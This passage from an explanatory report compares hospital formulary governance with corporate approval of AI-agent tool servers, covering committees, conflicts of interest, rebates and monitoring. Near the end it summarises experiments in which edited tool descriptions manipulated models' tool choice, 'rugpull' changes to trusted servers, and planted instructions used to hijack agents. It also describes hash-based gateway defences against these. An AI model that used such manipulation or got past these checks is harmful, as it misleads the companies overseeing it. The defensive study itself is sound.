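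Physicians and pharmacists also disagreed about the burden. A quarter of the physicians said that doctors had to go through too many steps to prescribe an unlisted drug, compared with 5% of pharmacy chiefs and 3% of staff pharmacists. Nearly half of the pharmacists thought doctors prescribed too many unlisted drugs, but only 12% of the physicians agreed. People who run an approval process evidently misjudge how hard it is to use. A company that wants to know whether its approval of tool requests is too slow should ask the teams that file them, including those that gave up.

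Most centers said that doctors appealed between 1% and 9% of refusals. This low rate could mean that the refusals were sound, or that busy doctors didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble. The formulary committee or a designated clinician heard appeals at about half the centers, and the medical chief of staff or an assistant did at about half, with some overlap. At 24 centers the pharmacy's own leaders were involved in appeals, even though pharmacists almost always made the first decision. Radomski and colleagues did not measure which arrangement served patients best, and only 49% of the people they contacted replied.

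The criteria for drug exceptions translate fairly directly to tools. A team might qualify if the approved tool has failed at the team's task, if the team can't use that tool for a technical reason, or if nothing in the catalog does the job. The permission should name the people, task and data it covers, and it should expire. These limits matter more for tools, because an unlisted drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, whereas an unlisted server used by just one employee could expose every customer's records.

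Hospitals reduce the need for exceptions through therapeutic interchange. Under rules approved in advance, a pharmacist can replace an unlisted drug with a listed one that should work similarly, without calling the prescriber, who can opt out. Software can suggest an approved tool when someone tries to connect an unapproved one, but swapping them silently would be unwise because nobody has established that they are equivalent. Microsoft says its employees get a "friendly nudge" if they connect to an unapproved server, along with directions for registering it.

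### Who decides about agent tools

Pinterest divides the decision among specialists. According to its engineering post, reproduced on enggist, every tool server that is more than a one-off experiment must belong to a named team and appear in an internal registry. It then needs approved tickets for security and for legal and privacy, plus a generative-AI review where applicable. The reviews also determine which groups of employees may use the server.

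These hurdles did not prevent wide use. sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026) reports 66,000 tool calls a month by 844 employees and an estimated saving of about 7,000 hours, or a little over six minutes per call. The servers' owners supply the estimates, however, and have an incentive to overestimate. The exemption for one-off experiments also needs monitoring, since experiments that people find useful tend to stay in use.

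Microsoft lets its staff use trusted servers of its own making in development environments without filing a ticket, but it puts riskier servers through full vetting. For example, a customer support team that wanted an agent to retrieve case histories picked an approved connector and had a first version running before lunch, without a ticket. The company says this shared process has made reviews faster but gives no figures, and it describes parts of the system, such as automatic detection of unknown servers, as goals.

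Elsewhere a single administrator may decide. When a customer brings its own server to Microsoft's products, an IT administrator reviews the server's details and declared tools, then approves or rejects the request, according to wombatech's copy of Microsoft's documentation, *Manage tools for agents in Microsoft 365 admin center*. The security team monitors the server's activity afterwards. GitHub also leaves its list of servers to the customer's administrators. An administrator's decision is quick, and everyone knows who made it, but the administrator may know little about the support team's work or the company's privacy obligations.

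Unless a company assigns the decision to someone, nobody is responsible for it. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* describes three ways servers reach a customer's agents: Microsoft activates new ones in its catalog, outside vendors publish them, and the customer's own developers build them. None of these routes requires a security review by default. The guidance tells customers to specify who evaluates a server and what evidence the evaluators need. The evaluators could be the security team, the platform engineers or a joint review board. The guidance recommends a vendor risk assessment for outside servers and a code review for those built in-house.

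On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, including CISA in the US, published joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). It was these allies' first joint guidance on agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The guidance covers five areas of risk, which TechInformed lists as privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability. Naming the person who approves each tool is an easy first step toward accountability, because anyone investigating a later incident will at least know whom to ask.

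### Agents that nobody approved

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that many agents and AI projects bypass formal approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82% of organizations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, although 68% said they were highly confident that they could see the agents they had. The two figures are compatible, since a company might feel confident because it has just found some. The security vendor Token Security commissioned the survey of 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

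A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), drew on 445 professionals, according to its sponsor, Zenity (2026). The Alliance announced that 54% of organizations reported having agents that nobody had approved.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of employees said they used AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, while 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organization used. "AI tools" can include ordinary chatbots, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about servers connected to agents. But the results suggest that executives are a poor source of information about what their staff have installed.

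The accounting and consulting firm EY polled 500 leaders of large US technology companies in early 2026. According to a summary by stateofai, 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, and 85% of the leaders prioritized speed to market over exhaustive vetting before launch.

A survey by the software vendor Gravitee found that 85.6% of agents went into use without full security approval. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), this group includes agents with partial approval and agents approved by teams other than security. An agent that the legal and IT departments had both examined would therefore count the same as one that nobody had examined. Shadow AI Watch also advises treating the result as a rough indication, because a vendor paid for the research and the sample came from companies already aware of AI.

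Most of these sponsors sell products that find or control agents, and a high figure helps sell them. The surveys also count agents, applications and projects rather than tools, and an approved agent may use an unapproved tool. The share of agent tools used without approval is therefore uncertain. But each survey found unapproved use to be common, even though their samples and questions differed, so a company with no record of unapproved use should probably doubt its records before concluding that there is none.

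Approval also has little effect if nothing enforces it. In the first Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% of respondents said that an action outside an agent's permitted scope needs a person's approval, 24% said that someone must log it, and only 11% said that their organization blocks it automatically.

### A committee or one accountable owner

A committee brings together knowledge that no single person has. The head of support knows what customers write, a security engineer knows how an attacker might use the server, and a lawyer knows what the company has promised its clients. A vendor or an impatient executive also has a harder time pressuring several people than one. A committee with a charter continues to work when a member leaves.

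The main drawback of approval by committee is that it takes time, and slow procedures encourage people to go around them. It also blurs responsibility. If 15 people vote for a server that later leaks data, each can blame the other 14. A single owner of the catalog can answer the same day and can't shift the blame so easily.

The Chilean evidence shows a risk of relying on a single owner. Doctors abandoned the slow committee and went instead to the medical sub-director, who decided alone, usually within a day, and approved nearly everything. The sub-director had no firm criteria and no regular reason to refuse, so the faster decisions did not help the hospital choose its drugs well. A catalog owner who must answer every request by the end of the day, and hears complaints only about refusals, could also end up approving nearly everything.

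The VA's hospitals used a more promising combination of pharmacist review and escalation. Pharmacists did the first evaluation against national criteria at 97% of centers, and 61% of centers brought in the committee or a designated clinician when a request raised further clinical or cost questions. More than 80% of both the physicians and the pharmacists thought their process controlled costs effectively. This is only opinion, but the physicians had no obvious reason to overrate a system that restricted them.

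South African health insurers also reserve committee review for harder cases. Perumal-Pillay and Suleman (2020), in *Understanding the decision making process of selection of medicines*, interviewed ten formulary managers at seven companies. A clinical team with expertise in particular diseases drafts a recommendation on each new drug, and a separate committee decides. The companies generally add a generic without review if the regulator considers it equivalent and it costs no more than the drugs already listed.

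A fast lane for tools can't rest on a regulator's judgment, so it has to rest on how little the tool can do. Companies already think this way about agents' actions. In the first Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. The same principle could sort requests for tools, for example like this:

| Request | Who decides | Time limit | If the limit passes |
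|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tool for public or harmless internal information | Catalog owner, under written criteria | One working day | A named deputy decides |
| Tool that reads confidential data or drafts changes for review | Catalog owner, after security and privacy reviews | Two weeks | The owner explains the delay and sets a date |
| Tool that sends, pays, deletes or changes live records | Small committee that includes the requesting team | One month | A senior executive takes over, and the tool stays blocked meanwhile |
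| Exception for a named person and task | Catalog owner, with an expiry date | Three working days | A named deputy decides |

Nobody has tested this arrangement, and the time limits are guesses that a company should adjust to its own staff and risks. Even a read-only tool can complete the "lethal trifecta", so the owner should check the agent's other tools before using the fast lane in the first row, and send the request to the committee if the combination would be dangerous.

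The committee could also hear appeals against the owner's refusals and review the exceptions once a month. If three teams have asked for the same unlisted tool, the committee can order a proper review, which the Chilean committees skipped. A company with 20 employees won't have enough people for all this, but it can name one owner and have a second person approve any tool that changes live records.

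Under these rules, the support team's original request for the order-lookup server would go to the committee and might take a month. The reduced, read-only version could go to the catalog owner and take two weeks at most. The shorter wait gives the team a reason to ask for less access.

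## Conflicts of interest

Time limits and voting rules don't help much if the people who apply them stand to gain from the decision. The employee who requests a tool may own shares in the vendor, and a doctor on a formulary committee may earn money from lectures about a drug on the agenda. Grundy, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability*, count a tie as a conflict even if it could only appear to compromise someone's main obligation. By that definition, a committee member who takes a company's money has a conflict even if they vote fairly. Conflicts are hard to study because researchers can count payments far more easily than they can tell whether a payment changed a decision.

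### Doctors who ask for a drug

Influence can start when someone requests a tool. *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies* (Chren and Landefeld, 1994) surveyed attending physicians at a university hospital about their dealings with drug companies. The survey covered all 40 who had requested an addition to the formulary between January 1989 and October 1990, and 80 randomly chosen colleagues who had made no request. Of the 120, 105 replied.

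| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requesters and other physicians: took any company's money for symposia or research | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.2 |
| Requested a company's drug: physicians who had met its representatives and those who had not | 13.2 | 4.8 to 36.3 |
| Requested a company's drug: physicians who had taken its money and those who had not | 19.2 | 2.3 to 156.9 |
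| Requests for drugs from companies whose representatives the physician had met, and from other companies | 4.9 | 3.2 to 7.4 |
| Requests for drugs from companies whose money the physician had taken, and from other companies | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Suppose that 30 of the 40 requesters had met a company's representatives and 10 had not, while 20 of the 80 other physicians had met them and 60 had not. The odds ratio would be

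(30 ÷ 10) ÷ (20 ÷ 60) = 9

although requesters were only three times as likely to have met a representative (75% against 25%). These numbers are invented, but they show why a ratio of 13.2 doesn't mean that a meeting made a request 13 times as likely.

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. For taking the company's money, the interval runs from 2.3 to 156.9, so the link could be modest or very strong. An interval this wide usually means that one of the four numbers in the calculation is very small, perhaps because hardly any of the physicians who made no request had taken that company's money. The whole interval is above 1, the value that means no link, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

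The last two rows of the table show that doctors favored the particular companies whose representatives they had met. Chren and Landefeld's finding counts against another possible explanation, that some doctors are both sociable and keen on new drugs. Such doctors would meet many representatives and make many requests, but they would have no reason to favor those companies. The link with money is much weaker in this comparison, and its interval reaches down to 1.0.

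These findings don't show that contact with drug companies caused physicians to request their drugs. Physicians were not randomly assigned to meet representatives, and a company has good reason to visit a doctor who already likes its drug, or to pay that doctor to speak about it. Chren and Landefeld adjusted for other differences between the physicians and found consistent results, but the adjustment can't establish whether the contact or the preference for the drug came first. They also counted requests without assessing their merit, so some of the drugs may have been excellent.

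An earlier survey, published in 1990, covered 240 faculty members in internal medicine at seven teaching hospitals in the US Midwest and 131 residents from two of the training programs. On average, they had 1.5 brief contacts a month with company representatives. A quarter of the faculty and 32% of the residents said that this contact had changed their practice at least once. Faculty who had brief conversations with representatives, or who received speaking fees or research support, were also more likely to request additions to the formulary. Like Chren and Landefeld's study, the survey cannot establish cause and effect, but the similar results make it less likely that the hospital they studied was unusual.

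### Committee members and the people who address them

Some of the most direct evidence on how conflicts of interest relate to votes comes from the FDA's advisory committees, which consider whether a drug should reach the market. Grundy and colleagues describe an analysis of those votes, which found that members with financial ties only to the drug's manufacturer were more likely to vote in its favor. Formulary committees are harder to study this way because many deliberate in private.

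Most states that run Medicaid, the US health program for poor and disabled people, keep a list of preferred drugs, which doctors can usually prescribe without extra paperwork. In *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Physician Members of Medicaid Drug Selection Committees*, Bachhuber and Sugarman (2022) searched a federal database of company payments for every physician on the 47 committees that advise on these lists. Of 261 physicians, 88 (34%) had received a payment in 2020, and on 12 committees most of the physician members had.

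Half of the physicians who received anything got $122 or less over the year, and 70% of all the payments were for food and drink, but one physician received $568,474 of the $1.1 million total. Research made up 87% of the money. A research grant may mean only that the physician runs a trial, but it can also pay for staff the physician would hate to lose. All six specialists in adult cancer and blood disorders and all four in adult hormonal diseases had received payments, and a committee can't easily replace their judgment.

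A 2018 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity and NPR found a higher figure, at least three in five voting doctors over two years. The longer period probably explains part of the difference, and the pandemic may have reduced company lunches in 2020. Neither count includes payments to pharmacists, who typically fill half the seats, because companies did not have to report them.

One psychiatrist on Arizona's committee had received more than $700,000 from drug companies since 2013, mostly for work such as promotional talks. Much of the money related to two injectable schizophrenia drugs that cost about $2,000 more than generic pills of the same medicines. Both drugs stayed on the preferred list throughout his time on the committee. The conflict was large, but it isn't clear whether it affected the committee's decisions. He was one of 16 members, the final discussions took place behind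 closed doors, and a colleague who learned of the payments still described his contributions as measured.

People who address a committee but don't sit on it can have conflicts of interest too. At a Texas meeting on antipsychotic drugs, 12 people argued for brand-name products. Five worked for drug companies and one represented a patient group with substantial industry funding. Of the other six, who claimed to speak for themselves, at least four had ties to drugmakers. One told the board that he had no financial disclosures, although the maker of the drug he praised had paid him more than $12,000 over two years.

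Insurers' committees also face pressures from inside the company. In *Determinants of HMO Formulary Adoption Decisions*, Dranove, Hughes and Shanley (2003) surveyed 75 pharmacy directors at health maintenance organizations, insurers that manage their members' care through a network of doctors and hospitals. Forty-one gave usable answers about seven popular new drugs. Four-fifths listed the allergy drug Allegra, for example, but fewer than half listed Viagra.

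To learn why insurers disagreed about the same drug, Dranove and colleagues recorded how often each manufacturer's representatives visited and how satisfied the pharmacy director was with the company. They found that relationships with drugmakers affected adoption, as did the committee's size and make-up, whether the insurer was a nonprofit, and how it judged its pharmacy director. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered 41 insurers and had no random assignment.

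The finding about directors points to a conflict that involves no vendor. A director whose annual evaluation depends on the drug budget has a reason to reject an expensive drug even if it would save the insurer more on surgery. Tool reviewers can be in a similar position. A security engineer who is blamed for every leak but never for refusing a useful tool will lean toward refusal, while a manager whose target is the number of agents in use will lean toward approval.

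### What the Medicare audit found

*Gaps in Oversight of Conflicts of Interest in Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined the committees that choose drugs for Medicare's private drug plans. It found that most of these committees defined conflicts too narrowly to catch them all, and that many let members decide for themselves whether they had a conflict and what to do about it. It also found that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, did not adequately check that each committee had the two independent members the law requires.

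The auditors found weak controls but no corrupted formulary, and the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that they acknowledged having no specific examples of conflicts. CMS replied that it reviews the plans' formularies anyway. It also argued, in a passage McCanne reproduces, that a formulary distorted by conflicts would raise premiums and price the plan out of the market.

That argument holds only if customers notice a bad formulary. Dranove and colleagues point out that people choosing a health plan often don't know which drugs they will need, and that a formulary is too large and complicated for most of them to judge. A plan could therefore keep a bad formulary for years without losing customers over it. CMS also rejected the inspector general's first recommendation, which was to define pharmacy benefit managers as organizations that could benefit from formulary decisions. The inspector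 general's website still lists that recommendation and two others as unimplemented.

### How a rebate can buy a place on the list

Pharmacy benefit managers benefit from decisions about which drugs a health plan covers because of the way drugmakers pay them. An insurer or its benefit manager can threaten to exclude a drug, or to put it in a category with higher copayments, unless the manufacturer offers a rebate. This is ordinary bargaining and can save money, but it becomes a conflict of interest when the organization that chooses the drug keeps part of the rebate and someone else pays for the drug.

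In an invented example, two insulins work equally well. Insulin A has a list price of $300 and a rebate of $200, while insulin B has a list price of $90 and no rebate. The benefit manager keeps 10% of any rebate and passes the rest to the insurer, and the patient pays 20% of the list price.

| | Insulin A | Insulin B |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | $90 |
| Patient pays | $60 | $18 |
| Insurer pays, after its share of the rebate | $60 | $72 |
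| Benefit manager keeps | $20 | $0 |
| Manufacturer receives | $100 | $90 |

The patient and the insurer together pay $120 for A and $90 for B. But the manager earns more from A, and the insurer pays less for A because the patient pays much more. The insurer could then lower its premiums, so the competition CMS relied on might reward the worse choice.

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the three largest pharmacy benefit managers, Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, alleging that they pushed insulin makers to compete for preferred places on formularies by offering larger rebates instead of lower net prices. According to the FTC, list prices rose, the managers kept some or all of the rebates and collected fees tied to the list price, and patients whose payments depended on that price paid more.

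Express Scripts settled in February 2026 and Caremark in July. Olsen (2026), in *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*, reported a tentative deal with Optum Rx in June. Caremark's proposed order requires it to stop discriminating on its standard formularies against versions of a drug with a low list price. Caremark must also offer its clients a standard plan that passes rebates on to patients at the pharmacy counter and no longer ties manufacturers' fees to list prices. The FTC projects that patients will save up to $8.5 billion over ten years, plus up to $4.5 billion from the rebates at the counter.

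The role of rebates in winning formulary places is well established, but because the cases ended in settlements, the FTC never had to prove its allegation that rebates unlawfully inflated insulin prices. AJMC notes that Express Scripts paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026) reports that congressional Democrats made the same complaint in October about both completed settlements, and doubted that they would lower drug costs much. NCPA represents community pharmacists, who have their own disputes with benefit managers.

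Many state Medicaid programs also add a drug to their lists only if its maker offers an extra rebate, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The rebate goes to the program that pays for the drug, so the incentive is better than the benefit manager's, but a large rebate can still get the second-best drug onto the list.

Companies have also worked around the committees through exceptions, so an organization can lose control even if it guards its main list carefully. Eli Lilly spent half a million dollars on lobbying and public relations in Florida to exempt mental health drugs from the state's extra rebates, and saved $7.3 million. Warner Chilcott's staff went through patients' files and filled in the forms that doctors use to justify an unlisted drug, sometimes with false information. The company pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $125 million in 2015.

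### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

The usual remedies, from least to most demanding, are disclosure, recusal and exclusion. Disclosure means declaring the tie, recusal means staying out of the decisions it affects, and exclusion means giving up either the tie or the seat. Nguyen and Bero sorted 20 states by the remedies in their Medicaid committees' policies, according to a summary in Managed Care. Four states banned certain relationships, 12 combined disclosure with something else, and four relied on disclosure alone. Colorado and Kansas stated that a tie would not automatically keep anyone off the committee.

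Disclosure takes little effort and lets committees keep their experts, but someone has to read the form and act on it. Arizona's psychiatrist had disclosed his work for drugmakers to the state agency, but his fellow members never received copies of the disclosures. Grundy and colleagues found the same weakness in ten countries in South and South-East Asia, where they studied 45 documents on 41 national drug committees and interviewed 21 experts. Committees consistently required members to declare their interests, but only six of the documents defined a conflict of interest, and none explained who should judge whether a declared tie was a problem. None of the committees published its members' declarations.

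Another difficulty is that members' declarations may be false or incomplete. In New York, a doctor resigned from the state's committee after journalists found payments he had not fully disclosed. The journalists could find them because US drug companies must report what they pay doctors. Grundy and colleagues were told that committee staff in some Asian countries search the internet to check members' declarations.

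Recusal was the main way of managing conflicts in the Asian policies. Ciccarello and colleagues describe a mild version in US hospitals, where a member with a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the item. That member can still have a lot of influence, particularly on a committee like those in Chile, whose members did not feel able to challenge a specialist. Arizona removed its psychiatrist after the reports about him. The governor also ordered members to abstain from even discussing a drug if they had a financial relationship with its manufacturer, according to an NPR report carried by Peoria Public Radio (2018).

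A recusal rule should also cover rival products, because a member who takes money from one company has a reason to reject a competitor's drug. But a wider rule leaves fewer people to decide. When the FTC voted to accept the Caremark settlement for public comment, one commissioner recused himself and the only other commissioner approved it alone.

Exclusion rules deal with conflicts of interest before any vote. Thailand's health technology assessment program forbids its researchers from taking grants, conference sponsorship or other benefits from for-profit companies. Sri Lanka bars from its medicines committees anyone who has worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. Arizona's order required the state agency to set a level of payments that would disqualify a member, according to Connecticut Public (2018).

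Excluding people with conflicts of interest can remove those who know most. Grundy and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem in small countries, but every adult cancer specialist on the Medicaid committees had received payments, which suggests that large countries have it too. Sri Lanka lets outside experts testify but not vote. This seems the best compromise, provided the committee is also told about the experts' ties. Otherwise it could end up like Texas, which Nguyen and Bero counted among the four states that banned certain relationships for members. The speakers at the Texas committee's hearing a few years later still had many such relationships.

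Bachhuber and Sugarman recommend that formulary committees adapt the National Academy of Medicine's advice for groups that write clinical guidelines. Under that advice, members disclose their ties, sell their investments and stop marketing work, and the committee excludes people with conflicts where it can. Bachhuber and Sugarman doubt that disclosure alone is enough, because it helps most when a committee can replace the conflicted member with someone equally knowledgeable. This is plausible, but the surveys of policies do not measure whether disclosure, divestment or exclusion produces better formularies.

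### Keeping sales representatives out

There is better evidence that rules can change what doctors prescribe. Between 2006 and 2012, some US academic medical centers restricted detailing (visits by drug sales representatives). Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 of these centers in five states. They compared 2,126 physicians at the centers with 24,593 similar physicians who worked without such limits, before and after each policy began. They used CVS Caremark data on more than 16 million prescriptions.

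Before policies restricted visits by drug sales representatives, an average promoted drug had 19.3% of its market. ProPublica's *With Drug Reps Kept At Bay, Doctors Prescribe More Judiciously* reports that this share then fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group. That drop is 8.7% of the drug's original share. Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017) reports that prescriptions for drugs without sales visits rose by 5.6%, and that more than 95% of these were generics.

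The change was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes but at only nine of the 19 centers. Stanford, one of the first to adopt a strict policy, was among the other ten. Its doctors prescribed fewer promoted drugs, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the other centers without a significant change may have had too few doctors for a modest effect to be detected, since the average was about 112 per center.

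Enforcement may also explain some of the difference. Prescribing changed more at the eleven centers that could penalize doctors or representatives who broke the rules. ProPublica reported in 2010 that Stanford was not enforcing its policy. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports interviews in which fewer than half of the clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institution's rules.

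The study was observational, and Larkin and colleagues took each policy as written without checking how the center applied it. Hospitals that restrict sales visits may also be doing other things to encourage generics. Even so, comparing doctors before and after the policies, and with matched doctors elsewhere, gives much stronger evidence than a single survey. One study in the systematic review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* found that restricting gifts reduced the use of new drugs more than disclosure policies did. Neither result shows that patients became healthier. An editorial published with Larkin's study warned that doctors who lose the representatives' visits need another way to learn about new drugs.

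### The same channels for agent tools

For agent tools, most of this influence is possible but undocumented. The exception is the text that vendors write for the model.

| Channel | What is known for drugs | What is known for agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| The person who requests | Requests follow contact and payments; cause unproven | Possible; no comparable study appears to exist |
| The reviewer or committee member | Ties are common; FDA advisers with ties to one maker favored it | Possible; no public record of vendors' payments to customers' staff |
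| The intermediary that keeps the list | Rebates win places; alleged harm settled out of court | Directory owners sell products of their own; favoritism is only possible |
| Payment for a place or a sale | Many states require extra rebates | Possible through paid placement, revenue sharing or reseller commissions |
| The product's description | Representatives promote drugs to doctors | Experiments show that wording changes which tool a model chooses |

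Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decide how outside tools reach their customers and also sell products that may compete with those tools. Drugmakers that bought pharmacy benefit managers in the 1990s had a similar conflict of interest. Microsoft also activates its own new servers in its customers' catalogs. These arrangements give a company a reason and an opportunity to favor its own products, but it could also have good technical reasons for putting its own server first.

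Listing rules can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's ban on unofficial connectors helps to keep out impostors, but it also lets a large software company stop a smaller one from offering a better connection to the large company's service. A customer can't tell from the rule alone how much each effect mattered to OpenAI.

A directory of tools might charge vendors for a prominent position, or take a share of what its users spend on a tool. A consultant who helps a company choose tools might earn a commission from a vendor. The closest equivalent to a pharmacy benefit manager's rebate would be a discount on a company's whole cloud contract in return for using the provider's tools. The finance department would see the saving, but the support team would have to work with a weaker tool. Before relying on a recommendation, a company should ask in writing whether the recommender earns anything from the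 choice.

Tool descriptions work differently, because they can sway the model's choice without influencing any person. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih and colleagues gave models a choice between a tool with its original description and the same tool with an edited one. Some edits merely praised the tool, for example by calling it the most effective for its purpose. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, used the edited version more than ten times as often as the original.

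In *ToolTweak* (2025), Sneh and colleagues used software to rewrite a tool's name and description until models preferred it to equally capable rivals. This raised the tool's share of the choices from about 20% to as much as 81%. Blankenstein and colleagues found in *BiasBusters* (2025) that models could favor one provider, or tools listed earlier, without anyone trying to manipulate them. If that holds for current models, a directory or application that controls the order of the list could profit from selling the early positions.

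All three experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the size of the effects today is uncertain. They show what vendors could do but don't measure how many do it. Anthropic's rule against descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools covers the crudest cases. An honest but flattering description is much harder to forbid, since every vendor wants to explain what its tool does well.

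A closed catalog is a fairly good defense here. If the company admits only one tool for looking up orders, the model has no similar tool to choose instead, so the wording of the description matters much less. People choose between the tools when deciding which to admit, and they can compare them on the same fifty customer messages. If the company needs two similar tools and the software allows it, its own staff can write plain descriptions for both. Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions made models spread their choices more evenly.

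The usual remedies need little change. The request form for the order-lookup server could ask whether the requester or a close relative has received money, shares, travel or a job offer from the vendor in the past two years. The reviewer and the catalog owner would answer the same question. If a company has only one catalog owner, the deputy who takes over late requests should also take over any request in which the owner has a stake. Free conference tickets and vendor lunches probably don't justify removing anyone from a small team, but the company could stop accepting them, as the medical centers did.

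## Monitoring, re-review and withdrawal

Suppose nobody involved has a stake in the vendor, and the company admits the read-only version of the order-lookup server. The reviewers judged the server as it was that week, and its developer may release a new version the week after. Hospitals keep checking on drugs after admitting them, even though a drug's composition stays the same.

### How hospitals watch an admitted drug

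The main check is a medication-use evaluation, in which staff compare clinicians' use of a drug with evidence-based criteria. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend one 6 to 12 months after the committee adds a drug, especially where misuse or harm is likely. Expensive drugs, heavily used drugs and drugs that have caused problems are good candidates at any time. An evaluation can inform a later decision or measure whether a new policy changed what clinicians do.

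The support team could evaluate its order-lookup server in much the same way, and much sooner, if the company logs every call. A reviewer might read 100 calls and check whether the agent needed the order's status, whether the customer got a correct answer, and whether anyone used the server for a purpose outside the approval request. Even a secure tool isn't serving its purpose if staff are still copying order numbers into another screen.

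The committee usually decides how often to hold a class review, although regulators can influence the interval. Reviewers can combine newly published studies with the hospital's own records of use and outcomes. They may find, for example, that doctors hardly ever prescribe one of three equivalent drugs. A company should probably also review its tool catalog agent by agent, because several additions that are harmless individually can create a dangerous combination.

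Committees also learn from incidents. Ciccarello and colleagues want them to review the hospital's own medication errors, including near misses, and those that other organizations report. US hospitals can get outside reports from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit, and from MedWatch, the FDA's reporting program.

A tool's closest equivalent to a near miss is a call that the company's software refused. Podala Narasimha treats a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign that someone is trying to hijack an agent with planted instructions. Outside warnings come from vendors, security researchers and public databases of flawed or malicious software.

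Some changes can't wait for a monthly meeting or even an expedited review. In a drug shortage, staff sometimes have to change how they use a drug before the committee can approve the change. Ciccarello and colleagues accept this, but they want shortages to be a regular agenda item so that the committee hears about every such change.

Much less is known about how often committees delete drugs than about how they add them. The guidelines call for a written deletion policy but give no rates, and there seems to be no good comparison of deletions with additions. Poor records may be part of the reason, since the South African committees that Matlala and colleagues observed usually heard only a spoken case for removing a drug.

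A company can easily count the tools it adds to and removes from its own catalog. If it adds four a month and removes one, it will have 36 more tools to watch after a year. That may not be too many, but someone should know that the number is rising.

### A pinned version can still change

Six months is too long to wait before checking a tool for changes. Metere describes a tool that is read-only at admission but later becomes able to change data, or adds an input that asks for personal details. The server's identity hasn't changed, so it would still pass an admission check that covers only identity and clearance. Errico and colleagues call it a "rugpull" when an attacker modifies a server that people already trust.

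A company can pin a tool server that it runs itself, meaning that it keeps the server to one exact version. This makes the server look safer, but it doesn't necessarily pin the dozens of other packages the server relies on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that the network security company Corelight found a pinned server on an administrator's workstation that ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

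The program that started the servers caused this. It downloaded each server's packages from a public site for Python code and kept a copy, but every couple of days it rebuilt that copy with the latest versions. One project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every underlying package, but the program did not use it.

Attackers sometimes take over a popular package and publish a malicious release that stays up for only minutes or hours. Suppose that one is available for six hours and that a workstation rebuilds its copy every 48 hours. If the timing is random, the chance that this workstation installs the malicious release is

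6 ÷ 48 = 12.5%

With 20 workstations that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one of them installs it is

1 − (1 − 0.125)²⁰ ≈ 93%

The six hours and the 20 workstations are invented, but the example shows why a company with many machines can't count on a short attack missing it. An attack on Corelight's workstation could have done serious damage, because the workstation's servers could reach 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

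Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to an exact state of its code, installing it once from a lock file with fingerprints, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages never changed.

The drawback of freezing is that old packages accumulate known flaws. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, checks the servers he maintains every night and updates any vulnerable one the next morning. If a company has nobody to do this, freezing helps protect it from malicious new packages but leaves it exposed to flaws in old ones.

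The problem is probably common. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogs, and the recommended installation for 23 of them fetched underlying packages again at each launch, each installation or each build of a software image. Fetching at each build is the easiest to control, because a company can record a fingerprint of the finished image and run only that copy.

### Fingerprinting a tool's description

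A company can't pin a server that runs on a vendor's machines, but it can detect changes to what the server tells the model. The usual method is a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Podala Narasimha's gateway, the checkpoint between agents and their tools, uses hashes in roughly this way:

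1. When a reviewer approves a server, the gateway computes a hash of each tool's description and input specification, and stores it.
2. When the gateway later fetches the server's list of tools, it computes the hashes again.
3. If they match the stored ones, agents can go on using the tools.
4. If they don't match, the gateway rejects or quarantines the server, so that no agent can call it.
5. A reviewer reads the new text and either approves it, which replaces the stored hash, or withdraws the tool.

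The company also needs to keep the original text, because nobody can reconstruct a description from its hash and the reviewer will want to see exactly what changed.

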